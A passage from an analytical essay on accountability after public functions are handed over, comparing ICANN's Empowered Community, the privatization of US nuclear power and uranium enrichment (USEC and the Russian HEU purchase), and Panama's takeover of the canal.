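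Bekele puts the legal fees for bringing a review in the millions of dollars. The fees and awards in her examples are far lower, but they leave out much of what claimants pay their own lawyers. The expense may be worthwhile for a business seeking a valuable domain, but almost never for someone who owns a single name. ICANN pays the Empowered Community's legal costs if it brings a review, but several bodies must first agree, and nobody has used this route.

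Charles Mok, a former chair of ICANN's user organization for Asia and the Pacific, replied to Bekele that her examples were "no doubt true". He defended ICANN more narrowly, saying it had included civil society from the beginning, even if imperfectly. This is compatible with her criticism, since users can take part in ICANN's discussions and still be unable to afford an appeal.

### When ICANN postponed its own reviews

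ICANN's bylaws also require regular community-led reviews of its accountability, its security and its directory of domain owners. The reviews began under a 2009 agreement with the Commerce Department. ICANN could have cancelled that agreement, so the planners put the reviews into the bylaws. In 2022, Drazek and colleagues recommended these reviews to anyone worried about ICANN's performance, but by 2025 ICANN had stopped holding them on time.

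The last accountability review reported in May 2020, so the next was due about five years later. ICANN postponed it while it considered redesigning the whole review system. In June 2025 ALAC asked the Empowered Community to request reconsideration, but no other body supported the petition by the July deadline. ALAC later complained that the others had dismissed it without explanation, although the ccNSO had published its reasons, according to BTW Media. The ccNSO shared the concern about delays but thought ICANN should pause and reassess its reviews before starting another.

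In May 2026 the board approved a bylaw change authorizing the delay. The Number Resource Organization described it as a temporary pause and reset in its *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026), sent to users of the regional address registries. ALAC saw the change as an attempt to legalize a breach after the fact. In its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), ALAC calculated that the next accountability review might not start for 27 months and might not produce recommendations until September 2029, more than nine years after the last ones.

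ALAC had raised its objections during the public consultation and said the board had adopted few if any of its suggestions. It also accused ICANN of giving priority to the next round of new domains, which will bring in money. The notice offers no direct evidence of that motive. ALAC was more specific about earlier reviews, saying that ICANN had still not properly carried out recommendations from a competition review that ended in 2018. This complicates ALAC's case for urgency, because another review would do little good if ICANN didn't act on its findings.

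On 1 June ALAC invited the other four bodies to support its petition. ALAC (2026) told them that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way". The ASO asked the regional registries' communities for their views, received no input in favour and declined. The ccNSO held a special meeting and also declined. The GNSO and the GAC did not offer support before the deadline. On 9 June the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) ended the process before any public forum or final vote.

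The other bodies could have agreed that ICANN was wrong to miss its deadlines and still preferred a redesign to the old timetable, so the outcome doesn't prove that they approved of the board's conduct. But ICANN missed deadlines that the community had insisted on in 2016 and then rewrote them, and the strongest objector couldn't get a formal hearing.

A month later the community successfully used its power to approve changes to the fundamental bylaws. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) records its consent to changes in how the community monitors the IANA functions. The board had adopted the changes at the same May meeting as the pause in reviews. Four bodies voted in favour and the GAC abstained.

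The two decisions had different defaults. The changes to the fundamental bylaws needed the agreement of three bodies, so the board had to persuade them. The pause in reviews would take effect unless three bodies opposed it, so ALAC had to do the persuading, and it had only a few days to find its first ally. Volunteers who work across languages and time zones will usually find it easier to withhold consent than to organize opposition.

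BTW Media suggests allowing more time to find allies, asking each body for written reasons, and holding a public discussion before a second supporter is required. The discussion seems the most useful, since it would let undecided bodies hear the argument without making decisions easier to overturn. Lowering the final threshold would be riskier, because a few bodies could then disrupt ICANN's budget over a narrow dispute.

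### How much unused powers are worth

In 2022 Drazek and colleagues wrote that the community had not been worried enough to use any of its powers. They took this as a sign that the arrangements were working, because directors knew the powers existed and avoided decisions that might provoke a challenge.

They had overlooked at least two uses. All five bodies had approved a new board committee in 2017, and the ASO had tried to inspect records about .org. The lack of petitions is also weak evidence, because the bodies may file none either when the board behaves well or when they expect to fail. ALAC's two defeats make the second explanation more plausible than it was in 2022, though they don't show how often the board has quietly changed a proposal to avoid a fight.

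Critics also complain that registries and registrars dominate ICANN, whose structure gives them plenty of opportunity to do so. The ccNSO consists of registries for national domains, and other registries and registrars share the GNSO with their customers. A challenge fails if both bodies object. Only one of the five bodies specifically represents ordinary users, and their At-Large community nominates only one of the sixteen directors. When the community first used its powers, in 2017, an executive of the registrar GoDaddy represented the GNSO.

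But being able to block a challenge is different from controlling ICANN. Representatives have to vote as their organizations instruct them, and many national registries are nonprofits or public bodies with little in common with Verisign. The governance experts NTIA consulted in 2016 thought a takeover by one or more companies extremely unlikely. That judgement has held up so far, but companies content with the existing rules benefit even without a takeover whenever a challenge fails for lack of support.

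ALAC says it represents more than six billion internet users, though almost none of them have voted for it and most have probably never heard of it. Even so, its 2026 petition was the only formal objection anyone made on users' behalf, and an individual without industry contacts would find it hard to get help from the other bodies.

After the handover, ICANN still has the "multiple accountabilities disorder" that Koppell identified in it. The Commerce Department no longer oversees it, but the remaining groups still want different things. In the dispute over reviews, ALAC wanted ICANN to obey its existing rules, while the ccNSO wanted it to fix the rules first, and ICANN could not do both. Because of the high thresholds, ICANN does not have to satisfy each body in turn, which should reduce the confusion Koppell worried about. But the thresholds also leave a body with a sound complaint and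 no allies almost powerless.

### Independence from governments

Mueller, who contributed to the 2022 retrospective, returned to the subject in his 2025 book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*. According to the Internet Governance Project's announcement of the book, he claims that ICANN's model has protected the naming and numbering registries from power struggles between states. There is better evidence that states can't control ICANN than that users can.

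After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains. ICANN refused within days, saying it had to stay neutral and had no authority to impose sanctions. If it had agreed, millions of Russians who had no part in the decision to invade could have lost their websites and email. ICANN might have given the same answer before 2016, but at that time the US government had to approve any change to the root zone, and both sides could have put pressure on US officials.

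The United States nevertheless kept more influence than other countries. Its courts have jurisdiction over ICANN, and in 2020 ICANN blocked the sale of the .org registry's operator after California's attorney general sent a letter urging it to do so. ICANN must also comply with American sanctions, so it may need a licence from the US Treasury before doing business with a registry or registrar in a sanctioned country. The Empowered Community can't grant that licence, even though it has the power to dismiss ICANN's directors.

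## Nuclear power and uranium: can a private owner serve a public purpose?

Unlike ICANN, the companies that took over nuclear reactors, and later uranium enrichment, from the US government had shareholders who would gain if the companies neglected their public duties. A reactor's owners could save money by spending less on safety, which would put people living nearby at risk. The enrichment company had to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, even when it would have earned more by enriching its own.

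### From a secret monopoly to licensed reactors

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission to take over the wartime bomb programme from the Army. The government owned every reactor and every plant that produced nuclear material (Buck 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*). The Commission controlled all technical information, which was excluded from the normal patent system. Companies ran many of the plants and laboratories, but only as contractors. According to *Nuclear Power*, a law review article on accident liability, private citizens could not possess the material used in bombs and reactors.

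By 1954 electric utilities wanted to build their own reactors. Herbert Marks, a former general counsel of the Commission, writes in *Public Power and Atomic Power Development* that groups favouring publicly owned electricity thought it premature to weaken the federal monopoly. Taxpayers had paid for the technology, so one could argue that it belonged to everyone, like the water behind a federal dam. Private utilities supplied about 65 per cent of the country's electricity, usually as local monopolies. Their customers could not switch suppliers if they disliked how a utility ran its reactor, so any control over reactor owners had to come from outside the market.

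The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed companies to own reactors if the Commission licensed them, but the government kept title to the fuel, which Congress called essential to "the common defense and security". Utilities leased their fuel until 1964, when another Act allowed them to own it. They still needed a licence to hold it, so the 1964 change affected who paid for the fuel more than who supervised it. It also allowed utilities to bring their own uranium to the Commission and pay for enrichment as a service.

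### What the neighbours gained

The 1954 Act gave the right to request a hearing to anyone whose interest a licensing decision might affect, and it allowed appeals to the federal courts. Trade unions soon used these rights. In 1956 the Commission approved construction of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its safety advisers doubted there was enough evidence for the design, and it did not publish their report. The unions demanded a hearing, sued and won in an appeals court, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the Commission. By then, Congress had required the Commission to publish its advisers' reports on reactor applications.

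A citizens' group opposed to the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland had more success. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had to weigh a reactor's environmental effects itself, even if nobody raised them at a hearing, so the Commission had to rewrite its licensing rules. But the hearings were better at forcing the release of information than at stopping reactors, and outright refusals were rare. No licensing board denied an operating licence until 1984, when one refused the Byron plant in Illinois, and the plant's owner obtained a licence later that year.

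Neighbours of the government's own weapons plants had no comparable rights, because those plants needed no licence. At the enrichment plants in Ohio and Kentucky, outside regulators began overseeing safety only in 1997, during preparations for the sale. The government exposed private owners to more public scrutiny than it had accepted for itself. This supports the view that a handover can extend public duties, as Freeman argues contracts can.

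The Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to promote reactors as well as license them. It paid for reactor research and wanted the industry to succeed, so refusing a licence could count as a failure of its own programme. For twenty years, opponents of a reactor had to make their case to an agency that wanted more reactors. In hearings that began in 1972, critics questioned the Commission's own experts about emergency cooling systems, and several of those experts turned out to doubt that the systems had been adequately tested. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which started work in January 1975.

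### Who pays for an accident

Utilities would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the full risk, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. A reactor owner had to buy all the private insurance available, then $60 million, and the government would pay up to $500 million more. The Act limited total compensation for an accident to this $560 million. A study for the Commission that year estimated that the worst accident it considered could cause $7 billion in property damage, of which the limit would have covered 8 per cent, but described such an accident as extremely unlikely.

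The Act also made some claims easier. Under a 1966 amendment, owners give up certain legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Congress later moved most of the insured risk from taxpayers to the industry. Today each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor owner must contribute to a common fund. Together these would provide about $16 billion, but compensation after the Fukushima accident in Japan has cost several times as much.

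People living near planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the limit, and a trial court found it unconstitutional. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1978, partly because Congress had promised to consider further help after a disaster. Victims of a very large accident would therefore depend on a future Congress for compensation above the limit. They would still be better off than victims of an uninsured company with few assets, who could recover little in court. But the limit also reduces what an owner stands to lose, which weakens one financial reason to be careful, and the licensing system has to make up for that.

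### An agent with competing interests

By the early 1990s Congress wanted to sell the government's enrichment business as well. Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons use more than 90 per cent. In 1993 the business became a government corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which leased two old plants that used enormous amounts of electricity.

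That February the United States had agreed to buy 500 metric tons of Russian weapons uranium over twenty years for about $12 billion. Russia would dilute it to reactor strength, and American utilities would use it as fuel. Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed the idea in 1991, when he feared that the collapsing Soviet Union could lose control of its bomb material. The American government made USEC the only buyer, or "executive agent".

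Choosing USEC made some sense because it had most of the American customers, but it also gave USEC control over a rival source of supply. Falkenrath (1996), in *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*, analyzed this conflict of interest before USEC was sold. Because of hidden government subsidies, USEC could produce a separative work unit, the industry's measure of enrichment work, for about $60, but it had agreed to pay Russia $82. It could not easily win more customers, so each Russian unit replaced one of its own and reduced its profit by $22.

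The $60 is probably the cost of producing one extra unit. A union official later put the average cost in 1995 at $78.50. The lower figure is still the right one for deciding whether to buy slightly less from Russia, because fixed costs such as plant maintenance stay the same. But Russian purchases were due to reach 5.5 million units a year, about 40 per cent of what the plants had been producing. Purchases on that scale left the plants partly idle and spread the fixed costs over fewer units.

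Falkenrath did not blame USEC's managers for behaving as managers of a business should. He thought the government could tell a public corporation to accept lower profits but would have to keep coaxing a private one. He also cited a government estimate that USEC was worth $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion under public ownership but would sell for only $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion.

### What a contract leaves out

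*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, offers a reason why writing a public purpose into a sale contract may not protect it. The paper uses prisons as its main example and assumes that a contract cannot specify everything that matters. A manager puts effort e, measured in money, into cutting costs. The effort saves c(e) but does harm b(e) to the quality of the service, and the contract puts no price on this harm.

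A private owner can make any change the contract does not forbid, and she keeps the savings. She puts effort into cutting costs until the last dollar of effort saves one dollar, so c′(e) = 1, where c′(e) is the extra saving from a little more effort. Society also suffers the harm this effort causes, so the best level of effort for society is where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, where b′(e) is the extra harm from a little more effort. As long as more effort does more harm, the private owner puts in more effort than is best for society.

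In the model, a public manager cuts costs too little, while a private owner cuts them too much. The manager needs the government's approval for a change, so he has to share the net gain with it. He gets at most half, and less if the government could carry out his idea without him. With half, he stops too soon, where ½[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1.

Suppose that effort costing e million dollars saves 20√e million. The private owner's condition is then 10/√e = 1, so she spends $100 million and saves $200 million. The table shows the results, in millions of dollars, when the harm is half the saving and when it is a tenth. The net gain is the saving minus both the harm and the cost of the effort.

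| Harm | Who decides | Effort | Saving | Harm done | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the saving | Private owner | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Half of the saving | Public manager | 6.25 | 50 | 25 | 18.75 |
| Half of the saving | Best for society | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| A tenth of the saving | Private owner | 100 | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| A tenth of the saving | Public manager | 20.25 | 90 | 9 | 60.75 |
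| A tenth of the saving | Best for society | 81 | 180 | 18 | 81 |

Private ownership comes close to the best result when cost cutting does little harm, but when the harm is large, the owner's savings bring society no net benefit. In the model, private owners also put more effort into improving quality than public managers do, because they can charge the government for their improvements.

For USEC, cutting costs could mean buying less from Russia. By Falkenrath's figures, avoiding all 5.5 million units would have saved $121 million a year. But it would also have done unpriced harm by leaving 30 tons of weapons uranium in Russia each year, enough for more than a thousand warheads. Few people would accept that trade, so the model favours keeping USEC public. The argument about improvements didn't help the case for a sale either. USEC promised to develop a laser enrichment process that the government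 had already spent $1.7 billion on, but suspended the work less than a year after going private.

The contract with Russia did specify yearly tonnages, which closed part of the gap. But it could not force USEC to accept more when Russia offered more, or to negotiate the next price fairly. USEC could also resign as agent, though it had to keep buying until the end of the following calendar year.

### Did the conflict damage the Russian purchase?

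The clearest case of USEC putting its own business first came while the government still owned it. In July 1996 Russia offered to supply material from 18 tons of weapons uranium the next year, but USEC would take only 12. Joseph Stiglitz, then a member of President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, later told the House Committee on Commerce that USEC had paid "what can only be interpreted as hush money" to keep the agreement secret. USEC officials assured a White House meeting that they would never slow the uranium deliveries, not realizing that some people there already knew about the agreement.

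In the model, a public manager cannot cut costs without the government's approval, but in this case the government did not know what its corporation had refused. Once officials found out, they had the contract changed to 18 tons. Only about 13 tons arrived in 1997, mainly because Russia stopped deliveries over a separate dispute.

Stiglitz thought the decision was easy because the sale carried large risks and almost no benefits. His council had concluded that neither regulation nor the threat of appointing another agent would be enough to control a private USEC. He thought a main motive for the sale was to balance the budget, although selling an asset brings in money once and gives up later income. He also believed that open debate might have stopped the sale. Earlier in the committee's hearing, USEC's chief executive, William Timbers, had defended the sale by saying that Congress had pursued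 privatization for thirty years and that taxpayers had received more than $3 billion. Of that, $1.2 billion was cash the government already held in the corporation's accounts.

The preparations for USEC's sale seriously damaged its uranium agreement with Russia. Under that agreement, USEC paid only for enrichment and gave Russia an equal amount of natural uranium to sell for itself. The Energy Department had also transferred about 73 million pounds of natural uranium to USEC, which made the corporation more valuable to investors. Neff's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*, in Arms Control Today, reports that three Western companies had provisionally agreed to buy Russia's uranium but reconsidered when USEC revealed plans to sell its stockpile, because the extra supply would lower the price. In September 1998 President Yeltsin threatened to end the agreement. Congress then provided $325 million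 to buy the uranium from two years of Russian deliveries.

The government itself caused much of the harm here by trying to raise the sale price, which the model does not allow for. The model treats the government as one body that gives full weight to the harm b(e), but in 1998 the Treasury wanted revenue and other officials wanted Russia's bomb material. Neff writes that national security officials raised the problem before the sale and were overruled.

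A year later USEC threatened to resign as agent unless the government paid it $200 million. GAO's *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000) found that USEC was earning less on the Russian material than it had expected when it went private, but was not losing money. The Energy Department refused to pay, and officials began interviewing possible replacements. Stiglitz had thought the threat of replacement too weak, but this time it was enough. In December 1999 USEC decided to stay, explaining that giving up the role would cost it more in the long run.

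GAO reported that USEC had paid on time and accepted shipments promptly, and that officials considered its work satisfactory. By October 2000 Russia had diluted 103 tons. Most of the shortfall came from five interruptions, three of them caused by Russia's difficulty selling its natural uranium. But GAO also found weak supervision. The government committee in charge kept no minutes and had no plan for replacing USEC, although a presidential order required one. When USEC asked for the $200 million, the Energy Department had to rely on USEC's own figures to judge the claim.

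### Neff and USEC disagree over price

By 2001 the costs had reversed. USEC now expected Russian enrichment to be much cheaper than its own, so it wanted to buy a lot of it at a low price. Neff calculated in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* that under USEC's proposed terms, it would pay Russia about $73 a unit at current prices and resell at about $105. He feared that Russia might eventually abandon an agreement it found unfair. He also warned that if USEC won the import duties it was seeking on its European competitors, it could control nearly all the enrichment available to American utilities.

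Neff proposed appointing a second agent. Russia could then sell to whichever paid more, and the government would not have to protect one company for fear of losing its only buyer.

Philip Sewell, a senior vice president of USEC, had negotiated the original purchase terms as an Energy Department official before joining the company. His reply, *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'*, argues that USEC and the government both wanted steady deliveries. He pointed out that private companies build submarines and satellites for the government without any basic conflict. He said USEC had consulted officials at every important step, and that extra agents would complicate an arrangement that worked. He called Neff's profit estimate completely wrong because it ignored USEC's costs.

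The comparison with submarines is weak, because a shipyard earns more when the government orders more submarines, whereas USEC's profit depended on the price it could negotiate with Russia. The costs Sewell listed do not explain the $32 difference either. He put transport, containers and uranium transfers at about $11 million a year, or $2 for each of the 5.5 million units. Financing USEC's reserve of 2 million units would add only about $3 per unit, even at 10 per cent interest.

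Sewell had a better answer on the future margin. The price followed a three-year average, so Russia would eventually benefit if market prices stayed high, and either side could ask for an adjustment if published prices proved misleading. Neff had already answered part of this by noting that almost half of the index came from markets outside the United States, where prices might not rise. The record supports Sewell on deliveries, but his claim that the government was "always in full control" is hard to reconcile with GAO's findings.

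In 2002 the Bush administration approved a price formula based on market rates and kept USEC as the only agent. Deliveries continued until December 2013, when the last shipment reached Baltimore and completed the purchase of all 500 tons, the equivalent of about 20,000 warheads. A private company served a public purpose for fifteen years, including years when its managers would have preferred different terms. The government helped with the $325 million and with an order in 2000 that protected Russia's payments from a Swiss company's legal claim, which had stopped shipments. The predictions that privatization would wreck the agreement were wrong, but it might have done so without this help.

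### The promise to keep two plants open

Congress also wanted the sale to preserve American enrichment. USEC signed an agreement with the Treasury not to close either plant before January 2005, unless a "significant event" occurred. These events included natural disasters and a collapse in world demand, but also a fall in USEC's credit rating below investment grade. The plant workers' union warned before the sale that the exceptions were "booby trapped". Its policy analyst, Richard Miller, said Treasury officials refused to meet the union about them.

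On 3 February 2000 USEC announced that it would buy back 20 million of its shares, despite poor profit forecasts. The next day Standard & Poor's cut USEC's credit rating below investment grade, which released the company from its promise to keep the Portsmouth plant in Ohio open. In June USEC announced that it would close the plant, and production there ended in May 2001.

Miller accused USEC of lowering its own rating on purpose. He quoted a Morgan Stanley analyst who wrote that week that aggressive buybacks could lead to a downgrade and allow a closure. Morgan Stanley had managed the share sale. The quote gives his accusation some support, but USEC's falling profits also gave the rating agency good reason to downgrade it. Whatever USEC intended, the government had accepted an exception that the company could trigger through its own financial decisions. An exception based only on world demand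 would have been much harder to trigger.

Enforcement was no easier. The NRC had to certify the plants, and the law barred it from issuing a certificate that would harm reliable domestic enrichment. It reviewed USEC's finances after the downgrade, but its chairman concluded that withdrawing the certificate would harm domestic supply. The government could find another buyer for Russian uranium, and USEC took that threat seriously. But it made no sense to threaten to close the enrichment plants when the aim was to keep them open.

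The financing of the sale had made the closure more likely. Neff reports that other companies had offered more than $1.8 billion for USEC, while a public share sale could raise only about $1.4 billion. USEC's board chose the share sale and had the corporation borrow $500 million to make up the difference, which added about $40 million a year in interest. The share sale also left the existing managers in place. Representative Strickland said the chief executive's pay package had reached $2.48 million. Workers faced up to 850 job cuts as soon as temporary limits on layoffs expired.

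Private ownership did not cause all of this. World prices had fallen, electricity had become more expensive, and the Russian purchases would have left spare capacity under any owner. In 1996, when USEC was still a public body, its board had discussed closing a plant. A government owner might have closed Portsmouth too, but Congress could have debated the decision, and Ohio voters could have voted against the politicians responsible.

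The sale also changed what outsiders could find out. Because USEC had been a federal corporation, the union could use an open-meetings law and a court order to obtain records of its board's discussions. Once private, USEC treated information about the Russian agreement as commercially confidential. But securities laws required it to publish its costs and uranium sales plans, which the government had withheld. Investors and anyone else who could read a prospectus gained useful information, while workers and local residents lost access to the discussions behind the company's decisions.

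### The government pays again

The government kept paying for enrichment after it sold the business. In October 2000 the Energy Department announced $630 million of spending, part of it to keep the Portsmouth plant on standby for five years. It later provided up to $280 million for USEC's attempt to develop centrifuges, which use far less electricity than the old plants. USEC applied for a $2 billion loan guarantee to build a centrifuge plant but never received it. Its remaining plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, stopped enriching uranium in 2013.

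With no working plant and too much debt, USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. It emerged that September as Centrus Energy, with its lenders as the main owners. The last delivery of the Russian purchase had arrived three months before the filing, so the bankruptcy did not disrupt it. However, the United States no longer had an American-owned commercial enrichment plant. Urenco, a European company part-owned by the British and Dutch governments, ran the only large plant in the country. This was enough for power stations, but international agreements prevent the United States from using most foreign-enriched uranium for military purposes.

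Centrus, USEC's successor, stayed in business largely by reselling enriched uranium. Much of it was newly produced in Russia, a supplier that had once threatened USEC's plants but had become hard for Centrus to replace. In 2024 Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers possible until the end of 2027.

The Energy Department has since been paying to rebuild the industry. Under a 2019 contract, Centrus installed sixteen centrifuges at the Ohio site, and in 2023 they began producing small amounts of a more concentrated fuel for new kinds of reactors. In January 2026 the Department awarded $2.7 billion for enrichment over ten years, divided equally among a Centrus subsidiary, the American start-up General Matter and the French company Orano. They receive the money only as they meet agreed targets. If one company falls behind, the Department can stop paying it and rely on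 the others, which it could not do when USEC controlled both the American plants and the Russian supply. But all three still have to build commercial plants, and until at least two of them succeed, the Department's threat to use another supplier won't be very credible.

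## The Panama Canal: does transfer to another government widen control?

The United States transferred the Panama Canal to Panama on 31 December 1999, under a 1977 treaty. No private owner was involved, so any change in accountability must come from differences in the people each government answered to and the rules it set for the canal's managers.

### From one board to another

The Panama Canal Commission, which ran the canal for the last twenty years of American control, was part of the US executive branch, under the Secretary of Defense. According to *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, at least five of its nine board members had to be American. Panamanians could hold the other four seats, but the US President appointed them and could dismiss them at will. The American members had to vote as the Defense Department's representative directed, so the four Panamanians could never win a vote by persuading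 one American. Even three members whom the law required to come from outside the government and to bring an "independent perspective" had to follow these directions.

The 1977 treaty gave the canal's top management job to a Panamanian from 1990. But he worked for an American agency, and Panamanian voters could not remove anyone who gave him instructions.

Panama wrote the canal's new management into its constitution before the handover. *Title XIV of the Political Constitution* makes the canal inalienable, so no government can sell it. It also gives exclusive charge of the canal to the Panama Canal Authority, an autonomous public body. The table compares the two boards.

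| | Panama Canal Commission | Panama Canal Authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Nine, at least five of them American | Eleven, all Panamanian |
| Appointment | By the US President, with Senate approval for the Americans | Ten by Panama's president, nine of whom need the approval of the Cabinet and legislature; one by the legislature alone |
| Term | No fixed term | Nine years for the nine jointly approved directors, with three seats changing every three years |
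| Removal | By the US President at will | Only for an offence or proven incompetence, though the legislature can replace its own director at will |

Panamanian presidents serve five years, so each fills three or six of the nine staggered seats, depending on when the three-year rounds fall. A president who also names a new chair chooses at most seven of the eleven directors. The Panama Legislative Assembly's *Law No. 19* (1997) normally requires eight votes to dismiss the administrator, who manages the canal for a seven-year term. Even a president who had chosen seven directors would need another vote, perhaps from the legislature's director.

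The handover changed daily operations much less than it changed the board. The constitution required the Authority to keep the Commission's departments, policies and labour agreements until it decided to change them. The view that little changed is probably close to the truth for most employees and ship captains.

### What elected politicians can still refuse

The board sets the tolls, but the Cabinet must approve them, along with the Authority's loans and annual budget. The board's chair has the rank of minister and votes in the Cabinet. Voters who dislike the tolls or the borrowing can therefore elect a president whose Cabinet will refuse to approve them.

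The legislature has less power. It can approve or reject the Authority's budget but can't amend it, and rejection requires an absolute majority of its members. If it rejects the budget, the previous year's budget continues, with any changes that the board proposes and the Cabinet accepts. If it doesn't vote before the financial year begins, the Authority's draft takes effect, so inaction favours the board, as it does under ICANN's standard bylaws.

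The Authority has an inspector general, but he reports only to the board, which can dismiss him at will. The board also hires independent auditors to examine the accounts, and the country's comptroller general audits the spending afterwards but can't block a payment. A more serious weakness is that the law allows most directors to be removed only for an offence or proven incompetence, so an audit revealing poor judgement would not be enough.

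Ship operators have a right to submit evidence and speak at a public hearing before the tolls change. They can also sue in Panama's maritime courts if they disagree with the Authority's offer of compensation for an accident. But they have no vote on the tolls, and the law bars claims for delays caused by congestion or maintenance.

### Larger payments and a national vote

Panama's government has received far more money from the canal since 1999. Under the 1977 treaty, the Commission paid Panama 30 cents per ton of a ship's measured capacity, a rate later adjusted for inflation. It also paid $10 million a year for public services and up to $10 million more out of any profit. At the original rate, 200 million tons a year would have produced $60 million.

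The Panama Canal Authority (2025) says it has paid the treasury $31.2 billion over 26 years, an average of $1.2 billion a year. For the financial year ending in September 2025, it paid a record $2.965 billion. gCaptain's *Panama Canal Delivers Nearly $3 Billion to Treasury After Drought Recovery* (2025) breaks this down into $2.372 billion of surplus, $591 million in tonnage fees and $2 million for public services. La Prensa's *Canal de Panamá rompe récord de ingresos con $6,600 millones* (2026) reports revenue of $6.6 billion for the following year, up from $5.7 billion, though auditors have not yet checked the figure.

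Part of the increase comes from a change of purpose. American law required the Commission to set tolls that roughly covered its costs, whereas Panama's constitution requires the canal to be profitable. Shipping companies and their customers now help pay for Panama's public spending. That seems fair to a country that gave up land for the canal and for decades received little in return, but it doesn't by itself give Panamanians more control over the canal.

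Panamanian voters exercised control in October 2006, when they voted on whether to build a third set of locks for larger ships. Panama's constitution requires a referendum on such a project. About 77 per cent voted in favour, but turnout was only about 43 per cent, so roughly a third of registered voters approved the plan. The low turnout makes the result a weak sign of public enthusiasm. It matters less for accountability, because voters could have rejected the project, a power they never had over the Commission's decisions.

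The new locks opened in 2016 and cost more than $5 billion, according to Crítica's *Canal ha aportado al fisco $31.231 millones en 26 años* (2025). Jorge Luis Quijano, a former administrator, told La Prensa that the old canal could have handled at most 340 million tons of shipping a year. The expanded canal handled 521 million in the 2026 financial year.

### Does independence explain the success?

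In *State-Owned Enterprises in Panama*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Fonteyne (2025) compares the Authority with Panama's other state enterprises. The Authority has been paying the treasury more than 3 per cent of the country's annual output, and it has a better credit rating than the government. The other enterprises together were a net cost to the budget between 2017 and 2022.

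The other enterprises are also much closer to politicians. The president or the finance ministry appoints their chief executives, and both the executives and the boards tend to lose their jobs after elections. In 2019 Panama's Corporate Governance Institute examined five of them, including the water company and the capital's metro, and found that on average they followed 28 per cent of international guidelines for running state companies. Fonteyne concludes that independence has been key to the Authority's success and recommends more independence, greater transparency and better oversight for the others.

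The comparison can't show how much of the canal's success comes from independence, because the canal also has a better business than the others. Fonteyne points out that it faces limited competition from other sea routes and serves a wealthy industry. The water company sells a necessity to people who may struggle to pay for it, so it could lose money even under excellent managers. The metro and the main airport also weaken the case for independence, because Panamanians generally think they work well even though both have politically appointed boards. Still, the canal's monopoly profits would have tempted any government to use the Authority for patronage or as security for its own debts. The law forbids the government to borrow against canal revenue, which has probably protected the canal's investment budget.

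The same protection limits what voters can change. Suppose most voters wanted the Authority to spend less on new projects and send more money to schools. They could elect a president who promised this, but the president would need several years to appoint a majority of the board, and might never manage it. The legislature couldn't move the money by amending the budget. In Grant and Keohane's terms, the directors are trustees of the canal.

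Fonteyne cites a 2016 study by Benjamin Gedan that lists three dangers to the canal: a populist president who ignores the Authority's independence, a financial crisis that leads the government to raid the Authority's funds, and public dissatisfaction with its independence. Unlike the other two, the third would be a legitimate reason to change the rules if Panamanians came to believe that the Authority served them badly. They could do so by amending the constitution, but that is a slow and demanding way to correct a policy.

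The government may already be getting a larger share. PortNews' *Panama approves $5.56bn canal budget with 12.9% rise in Treasury payout* reports that the legislature approved payments of $3.608 billion for the financial year that began on 1 October 2026. That is 65 per cent of budgeted revenue, compared with the 52 per cent of actual revenue that the Authority paid for 2025. According to WAM's *Panama Canal sees $5.56 billion revenue in FY2027 budget proposal* (2026), the Authority's fee to the treasury rises from $1.00 to $1.75 a ton while tolls stay the same, so the Authority will have to cover the increase from its own income. One budget doesn't show that the government is taking too much, especially as canal budgets can underestimate revenue. But if the share keeps rising while drought reduces traffic, the Authority could have less to spend on water supply and maintenance.

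### The families in the Río Indio valley

Each ship that passes through the locks uses fresh water, which the canal shares with Panama's main cities. A drought cut traffic to an average of 27 ships a day in the 2024 financial year, compared with 33 the year after. The Panama Canal Authority wants to dam the Indio River, west of the canal, and send the water by gravity into the canal's main lake. The reservoir would cover about 4,600 hectares. Its *Sustainability Report 2025* (2025) says the project would supply water to more than 2 million people and keep the canal working through extreme droughts.

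The project would displace about 550 families. Counting only toll payers and employees as the people affected by the canal would leave these families out. The project would harm them most, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

A Supreme Court decision in June 2024 made the reservoir project easier to pursue. In 2006, the year of the referendum, elected legislators had passed a law that reduced the official canal watershed, the area whose water the Authority manages. The court struck down that law and restored the wider boundaries of 1999, which returned 213,112 hectares in the west to the Authority's management. The Authority also approves public and private projects that could affect the watershed, so it now promotes the reservoir and manages the land the reservoir would flood. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and licensed reactors.

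The Authority says it held more than 200 meetings with communities between May 2025 and February 2026 to agree on rules for compensation. TVN's *Río Indio* reports that the rules cover replacement homes and land, crops, animals and lost business, as well as schools, health posts, churches and cemeteries. La Prensa's *Canal inicia negociación individual con familias de río Indio* (2026) reported on 29 September that negotiations with individual families had begun, using valuations of their property.

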